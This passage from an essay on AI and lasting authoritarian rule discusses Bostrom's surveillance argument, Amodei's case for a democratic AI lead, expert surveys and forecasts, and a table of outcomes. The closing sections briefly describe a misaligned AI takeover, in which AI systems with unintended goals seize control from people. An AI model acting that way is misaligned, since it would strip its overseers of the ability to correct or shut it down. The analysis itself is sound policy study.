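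Bostrom also answers the objection by suggesting that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might prevent a much worse one that a government would rush through in a crisis. This would be persuasive if governments stopped at the careful version, but a crisis could equally lead them to remove its safeguards.

Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what general protection would require. Readers often take him to be recommending the panopticon. A commenter made a similar correction to the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, and its writer accepted that Bostrom offers a reason for surveillance but leaves the overall verdict open.

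That verdict depends on how bad the two disasters would be, as well as how likely they are. Suppose global surveillance would prevent a 10 percent chance of devastation but add 3 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. If the two were equally bad, surveillance would be worth the risk. But permanent tyranny could be worse, because it would never end, while devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave 85 percent of people alive and able to rebuild. If tyranny were five times as bad, the 3 points would count as much as a 15 percent chance of devastation, and surveillance would do more harm than good. Both probabilities are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real ones.

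Governments can also reduce the danger without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else would need the machines, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do risky work. He notes that these measures cover only particular threats and might work only for a time. But it makes sense to try them first, since they involve monitoring a small number of laboratories and would be of little use to a government that wanted to find its critics.

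### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, accepts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, but he wants to limit what they do with it at home.

He fears four tools in particular. Swarms of armed drones could replace soldiers. AI surveillance could give a state access to everything its people say and do. Personalised propaganda could change what they believe, and AI strategists could help a government outmanoeuvre its opponents. The drones correspond to the scenario's condition of obedient enforcement, and the surveillance to its condition of early detection. An AI strategist might also help a regime avoid mistakes, but only if the ruler wanted honest advice. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* lists "millions or billions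 of fully automated armed drones" and AI that could break into any computer system in the world among the essay's more troubling ideas.

Amodei is especially worried about China because it has advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance system. He recognises that Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-supported repression by the Communist Party. His main remedy is to deny China the chips it needs. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years.

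Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would limit democracies' use of AI most strictly at home. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he opposes using it for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda under any circumstances. He thinks the US Constitution already forbids mass surveillance, but that AI could create situations its writers never foresaw, so he proposes new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. Because 38 states have to ratify any change to the Constitution, an amendment would be very hard to pass, but also harder for a later government to undo than an ordinary law.

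He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategists are a more complicated case, since a democracy might need them against an enemy that has them. His main worry is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes the same danger.

Amodei would allow democracies to do much more abroad than at home. The Decoder reports that he wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and to provide channels of information that autocrats can't block. Uncensored news would let people see how others live, which would weaken one of the conditions for lasting authoritarian rule. But an information campaign is hard to confine to foreigners. If an American agency published large amounts of material in Chinese online, some of it would probably reach Chinese speakers in the United States, either directly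 or through a chatbot, as China's own state media does.

Anthropic had already argued after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that democracies needed to keep the lead in AI. The lead matters to the claim that AI could make authoritarian rule more durable, because an autocracy that gets ahead may not have the effective outside rival it would face if it fell far behind.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to support American weapons development because of a danger that falls mainly on Chinese people. This is a good objection to justifying the weapons by repression inside China, since American drones would do little to help people imprisoned there. It is weaker against Amodei's other concern, that an autocracy with a decisive lead could extend its rule to other countries.

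Some critics focus on Amodei's interests. The Decoder mentions Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and accusations that the company encourages fear to limit competition. These interests are a reason to examine his argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that treating China so openly as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely. He also objects that Amodei's essay more or less commits Anthropic to racing, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. UIC Law Library complains that Amodei treats the commercial race as beyond human control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. One company's withdrawal might change little, but governments and companies acting together could slow the race.

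Racing can also concentrate power inside the country that wins. To stay ahead, a government may classify research, merge companies into a national project and give officials less time to test each system. Fewer people then know what the best AI can do, and even fewer control it. A national project would remove the rival developers whose systems might otherwise help stop a coup.

The size of the lead therefore matters. A modest lead might be enough to deter an autocracy without letting anyone dominate the world, but a very large one would protect democracies only as long as the country that held it remained democratic. If its leaders escaped their domestic checks, no outside rival could resist them, and Amodei's red lines would hold only if those leaders chose to respect them. He does call for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", but racing leaves less time to build them.

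Export controls are easier to defend than a merger of American AI companies, because they slow an autocracy's progress without directly giving any American leader more control over AI. If they work well, they also give democracies more time to test their systems and pass new laws, provided that governments don't use that time to race one another.

### What scenario writers and experts expect

Some sets of scenarios for AI's future don't include lasting authoritarian rule as a separate outcome. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. Their titles refer to unpredictable advanced AI, disruption of the workforce, an AI "Wild West", advanced AI "on a knife edge" and AI that disappoints. The scenarios deal mainly with how capable and safe AI becomes, who can use it and how it affects society. None has permanent autocracy as its central outcome, though seven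 years would be too short to show that a regime will last.

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, includes the scenario. In one of their worlds, AI fizzles out. In two others, AI far surpasses human abilities and either creates a utopia or destroys humanity. The remaining two, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", have similar technology but opposite results for people. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies expand surveillance, a small elite grows rich, and people can no longer resist oppression by refusing orders.

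Aaronson and Barak add that some people might see the same future as Futurama and others as AI-Dystopia. This fits the convergence scenario well. A rich, orderly state with AI police might satisfy someone who values safety and income but not someone who wants to start a newspaper. On this view, authoritarian rule could happen even if the technology worked as its makers intended.

The journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 73 percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The same share said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 86 percent said it about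 the spread of false information.

The question measured concern rather than probability, so a respondent could give a high answer for an outcome they considered terrible but unlikely. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and experts in machine learning aren't necessarily experts on dictatorship. The question also covered only the use of AI by authoritarian rulers, so the answers aren't direct evidence of whether democracies will adopt the same methods.

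For the more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three out of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 percent of the experts, and the centralisation of power came second with 23.5 percent. That is nearly twice the roughly 12.5 percent expected if the experts had picked at random, though more than three quarters of them did not pick it. The category is also broader than authoritarian government, since companies can centralise power too.

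The best forecast about democracies comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' political systems, currently classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay roughly the same. But if AI progresses rapidly, experts see about a 25 percent chance that two of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

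If this means at least two, and if the eight countries had equal and independent chances, each country's chance would be about 12 percent. But their risks would be linked, because the same technology and economic shocks would affect them all. The figure is still useful for judging Amodei's case, since it suggests that a democracy that won the race might have about a one in eight chance of becoming authoritarian within 14 years. Such forecasts are highly uncertain, because no large democracy has ever gone through rapid progress towards AGI.

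The forecast may also miss milder forms of convergence. A country could adopt predictive policing and monitor its critics without losing enough freedom for the Economist Intelligence Unit to class it as authoritarian. A country could also become authoritarian for reasons largely unrelated to AI, such as a financial crisis or a war.

### Who would hold power in each account

Companies could also end up with power over governments. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed about 350 experts and found that their top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them. CFR sees early signs of this in the June 2026 G7 summit, where the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined world leaders to discuss AI governance.

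A company's seat at a government meeting is weak evidence of corporate rule, since governments have always consulted large industries. The danger would be much greater if a government relied on one company to run its army, tax collection and courts, because the company could threaten to switch them off. Citizens also cannot vote out the people who run an AI company, as they can a government. A strong state could still nationalise the company, but the power would then be just as concentrated in the government.

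In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend would rule in place of any human group. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists such a takeover among the possible outcomes of AGI, alongside a world in which progress stalls, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope without much difficulty. Efforts to prevent a takeover can conflict with efforts to prevent convergence. A government that allowed only a few supervised laboratories to build advanced AI might reduce the chance of a dangerous mistake, but it would also give those laboratories and their supervisors more power.

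The table compares these outcomes. The last column shows what might still reverse each of them after it had begun.

| Outcome | Who holds power | How they gain it | What could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authoritarian convergence | Existing governments | They adopt AI tools one at a time, often for ordinary purposes | Elections, courts and a free press while they still work; later, splits among the rulers or pressure from abroad |
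| A state too weak to govern | Companies, gangs and armed groups, with nobody in overall control | Powerful AI spreads faster than governments can respond | A stronger state, which might then go too far |
| Global surveillance against catastrophe | States or a world government | They take emergency powers against a very destructive technology | Independent bodies that can refuse permission to use the system |
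| Domination by one country | The government that wins the AI race | It gains a decisive military and economic lead | Rivals that catch up; domestic checks, if the winner is a democracy |
| AI-enabled coup | One leader or a small group | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse | Rival AI systems, or people who still run essential services |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments and owners of AI, and eventually perhaps no human | The economy and the state stop needing most people's work | Votes, while elections still decide who governs |
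| Lock-in | A ruling group, or AI that enforces its goals | AI prevents rebellion, succession crises and changes to the law | A stronger rival, a disaster or a failure of the AI |
| Corporate rule | Executives and owners of AI companies | Governments come to depend on their systems | Competing suppliers, effective regulation or nationalisation |
| Misaligned AI takeover | AI systems with goals nobody intended | People hand over control, or the systems seize it | People could shut the systems down early; later, perhaps nothing |

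Several of these outcomes could happen in the same country, one after another. A government might win the AI race, lose its domestic checks in a coup and then try to make its rule permanent. Adding the probabilities of these outcomes therefore wouldn't give the total risk. Convergence could make some of the later steps easier, because a leader planning a coup would find the cameras, databases and automated police already in place.
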